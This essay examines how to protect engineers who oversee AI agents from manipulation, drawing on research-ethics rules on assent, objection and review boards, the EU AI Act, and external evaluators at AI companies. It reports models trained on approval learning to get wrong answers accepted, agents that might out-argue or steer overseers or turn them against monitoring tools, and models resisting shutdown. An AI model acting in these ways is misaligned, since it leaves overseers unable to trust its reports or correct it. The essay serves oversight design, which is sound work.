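Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to other people. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

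The ban covers more than the best-interests standard does, because it also counts harm to other people. If an agent tricked an engineer into deleting customers' records, the harm to the customers could be enough for the ban to apply. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, nobody needs to have intended the harm.

But Article 5 sets a harm threshold, much like Diekema's, and doesn't address most of an overseer's problem. The message that led to the right fix caused no harm, so it would probably be lawful, though a style of message that was likely to cause serious harm in other cases might not be. Forty true statements in two minutes may impair her decision, but a court might not call them manipulative or deceptive. Influence that nobody can explain might count as a subliminal technique even though she consciously reads every word, but the text is unclear on this point. A regulator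 would also have to show that she would otherwise have decided differently. That may be impossible for a single approval, and the most promising evidence would be a comparison of many overseers' decisions with and without the system.

### Can anyone define manipulation for an AI?

A law can leave hard cases to judges, but developers who want an AI system never to manipulate people would like a more exact standard, and Byrnes argues that nobody has one. He is writing about possible future AI modelled on the human brain, not today's language models, and he expects such an AI to care about achieving particular outcomes. It might also want to avoid manipulating anyone. But if its idea of manipulation is loose enough, it could gradually shift people's wishes towards the outcomes it wants and regard this as helpful advice.

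Byrnes starts from an ordinary intuition: if Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and not hers. He thinks they can do this only by picturing a person's will as uncaused. In reality wishes have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and last night's conversation. The better an AI can predict how such causes affect someone, the less it could mean to leave that person's will alone. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

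Byrnes then considers the alternatives. As a stopgap, the researcher Max Harms has suggested that developers penalise an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that true information also changes what people want. A more attractive idea is an AI that supplies relevant facts and has no stake in what people conclude from them. Byrnes sees a lot in its favour but rejects it because he thinks nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands. An AI could also learn from people which kinds of influence they approve of, but if it gradually changed their culture, it would also change what they approve of.

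The replies to Byrnes's post are good, and some disagree with each other. One commenter defines deception without mentioning free will: one party says false or partly true things that predictably give a second party false beliefs, and the second party then acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the first. The definition works, but it covers only deception, and Byrnes's difficulty is mainly with influence that contains no falsehood. Another commenter points out that some cases are clear, since people agree in advance to therapy and coaching. Somebody answers that many clients later feel their therapist or coach manipulated them.

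A longer exchange concerns an AI that reliably follows instructions. Its user could tell it not to do anything she would consider manipulative and to report any doubtful cases. If it favoured futures with pink ponies, for example, it would have to report that it kept describing them, and she could tell it to stop. The objection is that a very capable system could persuade her in ways she wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, though she would have been appalled to hear of them beforehand. It might also steer her away from asking about manipulation. This objection seems strong, and it applies to any safeguard that relies on the judgment of the person being influenced.

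Some researchers think there may be a precise, undiscovered definition of manipulation. John Wentworth argues that a general intelligence has to split problems into parts, and that the processes working on those parts must avoid hijacking each other, or the whole would never get anything done. If so, any such system would need something like an internal rule against manipulation. Byrnes replies that people manage by keeping the larger goal at the back of their minds, which suggests only that an AI should do the same with its supervisor's wishes. Wentworth grants that his argument doesn't establish what the rule would be.

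The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, has sketched another approach. As one commenter explains it, the AI takes an action only if the person's possible future selves would approve on balance, including the selves she would become if the AI acted otherwise. Suppose an advertisement could make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would be delighted, but most of her other future selves would be horrified, so the AI would not show it to her. This way, the AI does not rely only on the judgment of the person it has changed. Somebody must still decide which future selves count and how much, and the commenter expects bad results if very powerful AI systems relied on human future selves alone.

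Byrnes seems right that no existing definition of manipulation is ready to build into an AI. But he wants one that would hold up against a system far more capable than people, in every conversation. An employer needs rules for only one job, and those rules can forbid some good advice along with the manipulation. One commenter proposes that AI systems should not try to influence people's beliefs except in permitted ways that depend on the situation. Often that would mean answering people's questions without regard to what the answers lead them to do. But the systems could also help AI companies understand risks, and could sometimes act unprompted with the consequences in mind if they did so openly and without pushing hard. An engineer would lose very little if her agent followed a stricter rule, answering her questions about a change but never arguing for approval. A committee deciding whether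 to release a new model would need the exceptions, because an AI may have to explain a danger that no member has thought to ask about.

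## Assent and the right to object

An engineer may never be able to tell whether an agent's message was manipulative, but she can say that she doesn't want to go ahead. People who can't consent to medical research can often object too, by shaking their heads or pulling an arm away. Research rules tend to treat such objections as more decisive than agreement, and an employer could do the same with its overseers' refusals.

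### Agreement that falls short of consent

Suppose researchers want an extra blood sample from a nine-year-old girl for a study of asthma. She is too young to give legally valid consent. If the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports the study, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) normally requires her parents' **permission** and her own **assent** instead. Section 46.402 defines assent as "a child's affirmative agreement to participate in research" and adds that a mere failure to object does not count. If the girl says nothing while a nurse ties a band round her arm, she has not assented, even though her parents have given permission.

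An employer could easily implement the right to object badly. If an agent announces a database change and goes ahead unless the engineer stops it within two minutes, her silence counts as approval, even if she spent those two minutes on the phone.

What a child must understand to assent is less clear. In *Anything Goes?*, Birchley traces the idea of assent to a 1977 report by an American national commission. Assent entered federal rules in 1983, and writers have since extended it to adults with dementia, patients with disorders of consciousness, and chimpanzees. Birchley finds five justifications for it: assent might respect a child's developing autonomy, teach her to make decisions, help adults protect her welfare, prevent harm, or enable research that benefits children in general.

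These justifications can conflict. If the girl's assent is an exercise of autonomy, she needs to understand the study fairly well. If its purpose is to get useful research done, a nod might be enough, and asking for assent could even weaken her protection. Birchley concludes that the concept of assent is too loose to rule much out. That seems right, but the criticism applies less to objection, because many writers on research think a child's refusal should settle the matter, however much or little weight they give her assent.

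### When researchers may go ahead without assent

Under section 46.408, a review board decides whether the children in a study are capable of assenting, taking account of their ages, maturity and psychological state. It can decide for the whole study or child by child. The board may dispense with assent in three situations:

- the children's abilities are so limited that nobody can reasonably consult them
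- the study may directly benefit them in a way that is important to their health or well-being and available only through research
- the circumstances are ones in which the general research rules would allow a waiver of consent

A baby falls under the first exception, and a child with cancer whose best hope is an experimental drug may fall under the second. These rules give a child's objection no separate force, so if the board does not require her assent, she can still be enrolled in the study even if she says no.

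Her assent is never enough on its own. The board must approve the study, and usually at least one parent must give permission. For riskier studies that offer the child no direct benefit, both parents normally must. If parental permission would not protect the children, as with some who have suffered abuse or neglect, the board can waive it but must replace it with another safeguard. A child in state care can join one of these riskier studies only if she has an advocate with no ties to the researchers or to the organisation acting as her guardian.

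Only the exception for direct benefit has much bearing on overseers, because they are able to answer a question. An agent's developer could similarly argue that some changes are too valuable to delay for a hesitant engineer. But in research, an independent board makes that judgment before the study begins. An employer that wanted a similar exception would also have to define it beforehand, and the agent should have no say in whether a request qualifies.

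### Leaving a study at any sign

English law gives more weight to objections. Section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects adults who take part in approved research but lack the capacity to consent to it. (Clinical trials of medicines have their own regulations.) Researchers may do nothing to which a participant "appears to object", whether by resisting or in some other way, unless the action is meant to protect the participant from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. They must not go against a participant's advance decision or other statement if they know about it. They must assume that the participant's interests outweigh those of science and society. If a participant indicates in any way a wish to leave the study, researchers must withdraw that person without delay.

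If a man with dementia who has joined a memory study pushes the headphones away, the researcher has to stop that test. If he puts on his coat and says he's going home, she has to take him out of the study. He doesn't have to understand the study or say what is wrong with it. Before he joined, the researcher also had to consult someone close to him, such as his daughter. If the daughter advises at any point that he would not have wanted to take part, the researcher must withdraw him. Either he or his daughter can end his part in the study, even if the other wants him to continue.

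The one limit on stopping is that the researcher may continue the man's study treatment after he leaves the study if she reasonably believes that ending it would put his health at significant risk.

This approach is weak because somebody has to notice and interpret the signs, and that person is often a researcher who wants the data. Someone who pushes the headphones away might only find them uncomfortable. An employer can avoid most of this problem by giving the engineer a button for objecting. It could also apply the American rule that silence isn't assent, so that "let me think about it" doesn't count as a yes.

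A patient objects to something that other people do to her. An engineer overseeing an AI agent can do the same by ending a conversation that is wearing her down, but more often she objects to what the agent proposes to do to a database. Her employer should protect her ability to do both, because if she can refuse a request but can't leave the conversation, she will keep hearing arguments for granting it.

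### When courts override an objection

Outside research, an objection from someone who lacks capacity is one consideration among several in deciding what is best for them. The Court of Protection, which decides such cases in England and Wales, overrode one in December 2025. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust v EF & Ors* (2025), EF was a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome and kidney failure. He needed dialysis three times a week but had missed many sessions and cut others short, and was at risk of sudden death. He did not want to have dialysis in hospital or to live away from his father, who was his main carer and did not believe that EF's kidneys were damaged. An earlier court order had required the father to get him to his sessions, but EF still did not receive the care he needed.

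The judge accepted that EF's wishes were strong. He thought a court would probably not have separated EF from his father if EF's kidneys had been healthy, because his father had given him a home and a social life. Separation also risked harming EF's mental health. The judge nevertheless approved a move to supported living nearby, because poor dialysis was making EF's life worse and probably shorter. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection’s clear eyed assessment of parental commitment* (2026) adds that EF wanted above all to stay alive. On that account, the court overrode some of EF's wishes partly to serve a more important one.

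If EF had been in a study of a new dialysis machine, section 33 would have let him leave the study as soon as he showed that he wanted to. His doctors could still have continued the dialysis if stopping it would have endangered him. The rules differ because someone who leaves a study for a bad reason deprives researchers of a little data, whereas someone who refuses dialysis for a bad reason may die. English law on children's treatment even gives consent more weight than refusal, since, as Birchley notes, children can consent to treatment but cannot refuse it.

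An engineer's objection rarely does her much harm. If she is wrong, the people who depend on the database bear the consequences. When the change is routine, they might wait a day for something they would hardly have noticed, so objecting is closer to leaving a study than to refusing dialysis. Objecting during an outage that has cut a hospital off from its patients' records is closer to refusing dialysis, and her employer needs a different rule for that situation.

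EF's case also shows that objections can result from someone else's influence. The court heard that his father had considerable influence over his views, and that EF was unlikely to understand his condition while this continued. An agent could likewise turn an engineer against a tool that monitors the agent, so the right to object should cover what the agent does, not what other people do to monitor it.

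### Objections without reasons

Some people think an objection should count only if the person can defend it. A patient may refuse a scan because he has mistaken the machine for something else. A refusal may also not reflect what the person generally wants, which is why some researchers get to know participants with dementia well enough to recognise when they are comfortable. At work, colleagues can't learn from unexplained objections, and an engineer who hasn't read a request properly can hide that by refusing it.

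But people often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. An engineer who has seen several migrations fail may be uneasy about the next one long before she finds the faulty step. Asking for reasons also favours whoever argues best. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI models were more persuasive than world championship debaters, so an engineer who had to out-argue an agent to keep her objection in force would often fail, even when she was right.

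Overriding objections does harm of its own. Birchley cites a suggestion that pretending to consult someone may be worse than not consulting her, and points to the well-documented effects of learned helplessness, in which people who find that their actions make no difference stop trying. An engineer whose manager overrules every objection will probably make fewer of them, and the manager might then think the agent had improved.

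The case for heeding unexplained objections seems stronger for overseers than for patients, because the agent they are arguing with is unusually good at arguing and because a mistaken refusal usually does little harm. The employer can still ask for reasons, but it can let the objection take effect first and have the engineer explain it later, to a colleague rather than to the agent. If she can't explain it, the colleague learns less, but that alone doesn't justify going ahead with what she objected to.

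### What approval is worth after training on approval

Agreement can mislead in medicine too. Birchley cites a study in which people with dementia tended to express agreement and approval when they talked to clinicians. Some people with dementia also hide that they haven't understood, and professional carers may ignore obvious misunderstandings to spare them embarrassment. When developers train a language model on raters' preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they do something like redesigning a medical procedure thousands of times to find the version that makes patients show agreement, which nobody does in medicine.

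Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on human evaluators. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

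For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on people's judgments of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbots. They did not have enough human ratings of programs, so for the programming task they used an automatic score that imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
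|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, imitation of students' checks | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. Carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval, because the readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for approval, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. An automatic detector had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models trained on approval.

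These percentages can't be applied to current systems, because the models were small even for 2024 and there were only ten students. But the basic problem remains. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a model that had to satisfy only an AI judge also learned to get wrong answers accepted, although adding a critic delayed this considerably. Wen and colleagues also point out that developers may miss the problem in spot checks, because the same answers can mislead them too.

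The table also shows that objections to wrong answers fell by between a quarter and a little under a half after training. The students declined to accept about 70% of the wrong programs before training and about 52% afterwards. Readers' objections fell from 59% to 35% with one model and from 53% to 30% with the other. This fall is the main reason to treat approval and objection differently. An objection is more believable because the overseer made it despite the training, whereas approval may be a response to the request's merits or to something the model learned in training that wins approval.

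### A rule that works in one direction

An employer could let an overseer's objection stop the system at once, but never let the system act on her agreement alone. Some invented numbers can help test this rule.

Suppose an agent makes 50 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and an overseer objects to 60% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. She stops 30 harmful requests and lets 20 through, and she also stops 50 harmless ones. If influence halves her objections to harmful requests and changes nothing else, she stops 15 of them and lets 35 through. Halving is slightly worse than anything Wen and colleagues measured.

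The number of harmful requests getting through has risen by three quarters. Her employer might not notice, because her overall approval rate has risen only from 92.4% (970 of 1,050 requests) to 93.8% (985 requests).

| | Chance that it is harmful, before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| A request she approves | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| A request she objects to | 37.5% | 23.1% |

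Her objections are well worth heeding, although most are false alarms even before the influence. A request she objects to is about eight times as likely to be harmful as an average request before the influence, and nearly five times as likely after it. Her approval never proved that a request was safe, and after the influence it gives her employer little information about safety.

The second half of the rule requires something besides her approval, such as a successful test of the backup or a check by a colleague who has not read the agent's case. Suppose this colleague is as accurate as she was before the influence, and his mistakes are independent of hers.

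| | Harmful requests carried out (of 50) | Harmless requests stopped (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 20 | 50 |
| Overseer alone, influenced | 35 | 50 |
| Overseer alone, never objects | 50 | 0 |
| One-sided rule | 8 | about 98 |
| One-sided rule, overseer influenced | 14 | about 98 |
| One-sided rule, overseer never objects | 20 | 50 |

Even if the agent could persuade the overseer every time, the colleague would still protect her employer, which would have no protection without the rule. The rule would also stop about 48 additional harmless requests, roughly four for each harmful request the check prevents, or a little over two if the overseer has come under influence. This seems worthwhile for a live database, but an agent that only renames files doesn't need the rule.

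The benefit shrinks quickly if the colleague isn't independent. If he reads the agent's case and it halves his objections too, about 25 harmful requests get through instead of 14. If he misses exactly the same requests as the overseer, 35 get through.

For the overseer's objections to protect anyone, lifting one should require new evidence, such as a successful test, and not just the colleague's disagreement. If he could lift any objection he disagreed with, he would effectively decide every request. Her objections would only cause delay, and 20 harmful requests would be carried out and 50 harmless ones stopped, however good her judgment was.

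The agent must not be able to keep asking after an objection, either. Suppose it may make each request up to three times, and the overseer has an independent 60% chance of objecting to a harmful one each time. She would object all three times in 0.6³, or about 22%, of cases, so she would eventually approve about 39 of the 50 harmful requests, even though nothing has influenced her. Real overseers would remember the earlier request, so this exaggerates the effect. It would still be sensible for an objection to cover the action itself, however the agent words its next request.

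Stopping "at once" also needs some care, because an agent that stops halfway through moving records could leave them in neither the old place nor the new one. The exception in section 33 for treatment that would be dangerous to stop is a useful model, but it leaves the judgment to the researcher, who may want to continue. An agent should not have that discretion. Engineers can decide beforehand which steps it must finish or undo when someone stops it, and it should do nothing else. For emergencies, the employer could name a person who may lift an objection without waiting for a test and who must answer for the result.

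### Models that must accept being stopped

The rule is of little use if the system resists being stopped. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own AI models. The code would forbid the models to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Users and operators could not override its red lines. Any AI systems to which a model delegated work would also have to obey shutdown instructions. Otherwise, they could continue the work after the model had stopped.

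According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they finished the task. Microsoft put the draft out for six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft shows what the company intends but is not yet evidence of how its models behave.

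The phrase "authorised people" leaves employers to decide who may stop an agent. Under section 33, a man with dementia needs no authority to leave a study. Similarly, an engineer who sees an agent damaging a database should not have to find a manager before stopping it. Her employer should therefore authorise everyone who oversees the agent, and each of them should be able to act alone.

A model could keep these commitments and still be so persuasive that nobody ever stops it. The draft also forbids deception and would require models to communicate in ways people can understand, but a model could meet both requirements with forty clear, true statements that an engineer might not be able to weigh in two minutes. An employer can test whether an agent accepts being stopped by stopping it without warning at different points in its work. The employer also needs planted requests to find out whether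 its engineers would still stop the agent when it matters.

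## Review boards and outside monitors

An employer that plants fake requests to test its own engineers is judging its own work and may be slow to act on a bad result. Medical researchers have a similar conflict of interest. In most countries, a committee outside the research team must approve a study before it starts. In large trials, a separate committee monitors the results and can recommend stopping early.

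### What a review board does

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. As Bard recounts in *AI’s Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, the scandal led to today's American rules on research. Expert review alone was not enough to protect the men. In 1969, a government panel made up almost entirely of doctors considered the study and recommended continuing it.

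Federal rules now require a review board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, someone who isn't a scientist, and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board must find that researchers have kept the risks as low as they reasonably can, that the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge justify those risks, and that the choice of participants is fair. It also checks the arrangements for consent, privacy and, where appropriate, safety monitoring. It can suspend a study that breaks the rules or causes unexpected serious harm.

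Review boards exist to protect the people in a study. Under federal rules, they are supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. A board for AI oversight would need a wider remit, because when an AI influences an engineer, the people most at risk are those whose records are in her database.

### Four levels of risk for children

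The Code of Federal Regulations sorts research with children into four levels, based on how risky it is and whether the child might benefit. "Minimal" risk means roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine check-up. All four levels require adequate arrangements for getting the child's assent and the parents' permission.

| Section | Kind of study | What else has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Nothing further |
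| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives |
| 46.406 | More than minimal risk and no direct benefit | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal, the procedures resemble what the child already goes through, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition |
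| 46.407 | Any other study that might help with a serious problem affecting children | The Secretary of Health and Human Services approves it after consulting experts and the public |

The rules set no fixed limit on risk when research may benefit the child, but a low limit when it can't. An extra blood sample from a girl with asthma would probably fall under 46.404, and a new inhaler that might help her under 46.405. To sedate her for a scan that could only help future patients, researchers would have to persuade the board that sedation was a minor increase over minimal risk.

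The burden of proof is the most useful part of this test for overseers. A board must find that a risk is minimal, and it can't do that just because the risk is unknown. Nobody has measured how months of work with an AI agent affect an engineer's judgment, so a board that applied the test correctly could not put the agent in the lowest risk category. It would first want results from a trial in which the engineer's approvals had no real effect.

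Researchers may include children in state care in studies under section 46.406 or 46.407 only if the study concerns their status as wards or takes place somewhere like a school or hospital where most of the participating children are not wards. Under section 46.409, the board must also require an advocate for each ward, in addition to the guardian. The advocate must have suitable experience and agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child is in the study. The advocate must not be associated with the research, the researchers or the organisation acting as guardian, except as an advocate or a member of the board.

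That last requirement allows for the possibility that the guardian has its own interests. An engineer's employer is in a similar position, because it is responsible for her oversight but also wants the agent's work finished. An advocate could speak for the people in the database, who don't know that anyone is making decisions about their records. As under the rule for wards, the advocate would serve for as long as the agent was in use and have no other ties to the employer or the agent's developer.

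### Research on adults who cannot consent

English law starts from a ban. Section 30 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes "intrusive" research on a person who lacks capacity unlawful unless an authorised body has approved the project. Research is intrusive if doing it to a capable adult without her consent would be unlawful. Under section 31, the body may approve a project only if:

- it concerns the condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or the treatment of that condition
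- there are reasonable grounds to believe that research confined to people who can consent would be less effective
- it may benefit the person without a disproportionate burden, or it aims at knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the same or a similar condition

If the project offers only knowledge, the risk must also be negligible, and researchers may not significantly restrict the person's freedom or privacy or do anything unduly invasive. Under these rules, a man with dementia could join a memory study but not a study of sunburn, however safe it was.

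Section 32 requires the researcher to consult someone who cares for the man or takes an interest in his welfare, and who isn't paid to do so. If she can't find anyone, she must nominate a person with no connection to the project. In an emergency, she may go ahead without this consultation if a doctor outside the project agrees. If there is no time to get a doctor's agreement, she must follow a procedure that the authorised body approved in advance. Either way, she must stop relying on the exception once the urgency has passed.

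Berger (2011), in *Is best interests a relevant decision making standard for enrolling non-capacitated subjects*, objects to the common justification that taking part in such research is in the patient's best interests. That standard calls for the option with the highest net benefit, which a clinical study rarely is. The objection is sound, and it explains why the law puts so much weight on limiting risk. Section 31 openly allows some studies that do nothing for the person in them. A board for overseers could likewise acknowledge that an agent's influence will seldom be the best thing for the engineer, and still ask whether the effects of that influence stay within a limit and whether a safer method would get the same work done.

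The condition about people who can consent also applies to AI. A company that wants to know how persuasive its new model is should test it on volunteers who know the test's purpose before testing it on engineers guarding a live database. Under section 33, the researcher must withdraw a participant if she has reason to think the project no longer meets the conditions for approval. The obvious equivalent for an AI agent is that approval of one version should not cover the next.

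### Treatments nobody can explain

A board can approve a trial of a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, provided that researchers can limit the exposure and measure the results.

The first step is to expose a few people at a time. Early drug trials typically give low doses to a few dozen volunteers, and researchers move on to hundreds and then thousands only if those trials go well. Even a tiny trial can move too fast. In 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys, about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The doses were so close together that the first man's reaction came too late to spare the others, and experts afterwards recommended longer gaps. An employer that gives a new AI agent to all its engineers at once is repeating this mistake.

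The second step is to measure what matters to patients. In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a sign of a higher risk of death, so doctors expected that suppressing them with the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, and its sponsor stopped both drugs in 1989 on the advice of a monitoring committee. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The doctors' reasoning had misled them, but counting deaths exposed the harm without requiring anyone to explain how the drugs worked.

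A **data monitoring committee** does this counting while a trial is still running. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians from outside the research team, can see how each group is doing, while the researchers can't. The committee normally follows stopping rules agreed beforehand, because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If it tests a useless drug five times during a trial, using the ordinary 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly seeing an effect. One common solution is to stop early only if the difference between the groups exceeds three standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce.

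Setting the rule in advance also leaves much less to argue about when a bad result arrives. This advantage matters more for overseers than for drug trials.

The committee generally only makes recommendations, though, and the trial's sponsor decides whether to follow them. A sponsor that ignored them would have to answer to the review board and often to a drug regulator. A monitor of AI influence would need a similar authority to back its recommendations.

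### How well boards protect people

Nobody knows how much harm review boards prevent. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found much evidence on how the boards work and how much they differ, but very little on whether they protect participants. A board's successes are hard to count because no one can observe the harm that a dangerous study would have caused if it had gone ahead.

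In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on an undercover test of commercial review boards. Its investigators invented a company and a surgical gel that doctors were supposed to pour into patients' abdomens, and sent the proposal to three boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it unanimously. In 2023 the GAO reported that the main federal office for research protection carried out only three or four routine inspections a year, although there were some 2,300 boards, and that the government had not worked out how to judge whether boards were effective.

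Boards also disagree about levels of risk. Shah and colleagues (2004) asked 188 board chairs to classify procedures for research with children. For allergy skin tests, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. If the test offered no direct benefit to the child, some boards would approve it routinely, while others would have no power to approve it. In a study by Green and colleagues (2006), researchers submitted one observational project to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

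Some disagreement among review boards is reasonable, since the rules require judgment and local circumstances differ. But boards would probably disagree even more about risk categories for AI agents, because board chairs are familiar with skin tests, while hardly anyone has data on how an agent's arguments affect their readers.

### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small for people to notice in themselves. The researchers pointed out that on a service of Facebook's size,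 even a much smaller effect could affect hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

No board approved the experiment beforehand. Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University. Its board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules because it was a private company using its own money. For consent, it relied on the terms users accept when they open an account. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of informed consent.

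A university ethics committee reviewed the plan for the Reddit experiment by researchers in Zurich, in which AI-run accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers posted more than 1,700 undisclosed AI-written comments, although the forum's rules prohibited them. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched to arguments tailored to each user's apparent age, sex, politics and other traits without going back to the committee. They falsely told the model that inferred those traits that the users had given informed consent. After the moderators complained in 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter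 reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

Anyone could have understood how Facebook and the Zurich team were trying to influence people if someone had told them. Facebook's experiment fell outside the rules because of who ran and funded it. An AI company that tried a more persuasive style on its own raters would usually fall outside the American rules for the same reason. Zurich's committee had reservations but could not enforce them, and it approved a plan that the researchers could then change. A company could fix these ordinary defects by giving a board authority over any test or release that might influence its overseers and requiring fresh approval after each significant change.

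### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders access to internal information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

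Six METR employees now work at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto their conclusions. METR's earlier terms were worse. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed all of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing.

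Redaction can still remove much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust.

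OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce, a nonprofit, will see a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

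Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

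Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's complaint is especially relevant to protecting overseers because an engineer who has noticed her colleagues becoming careless is more likely to mention it in a chat than in a safety report.

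| | US review board | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Mostly what researchers submit | Much of what an employee sees | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| Who pays | The institution, or the sponsor if the board is commercial | METR takes no payment from the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
| What it may publish | Usually little, as most boards work in private | Its findings, less redactions | Its findings on released models, less redactions |
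| What it can stop | The study, before or after it starts | Nothing, under the announced terms | Nothing, though it can appeal to a committee of OpenAI's parent foundation |

The evaluators compare well with a review board on everything except power. They see far more than a board that meets once a month to read forms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, only access and free use of models. A commercial board, by contrast, is funded by fees from the companies whose studies it reviews. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

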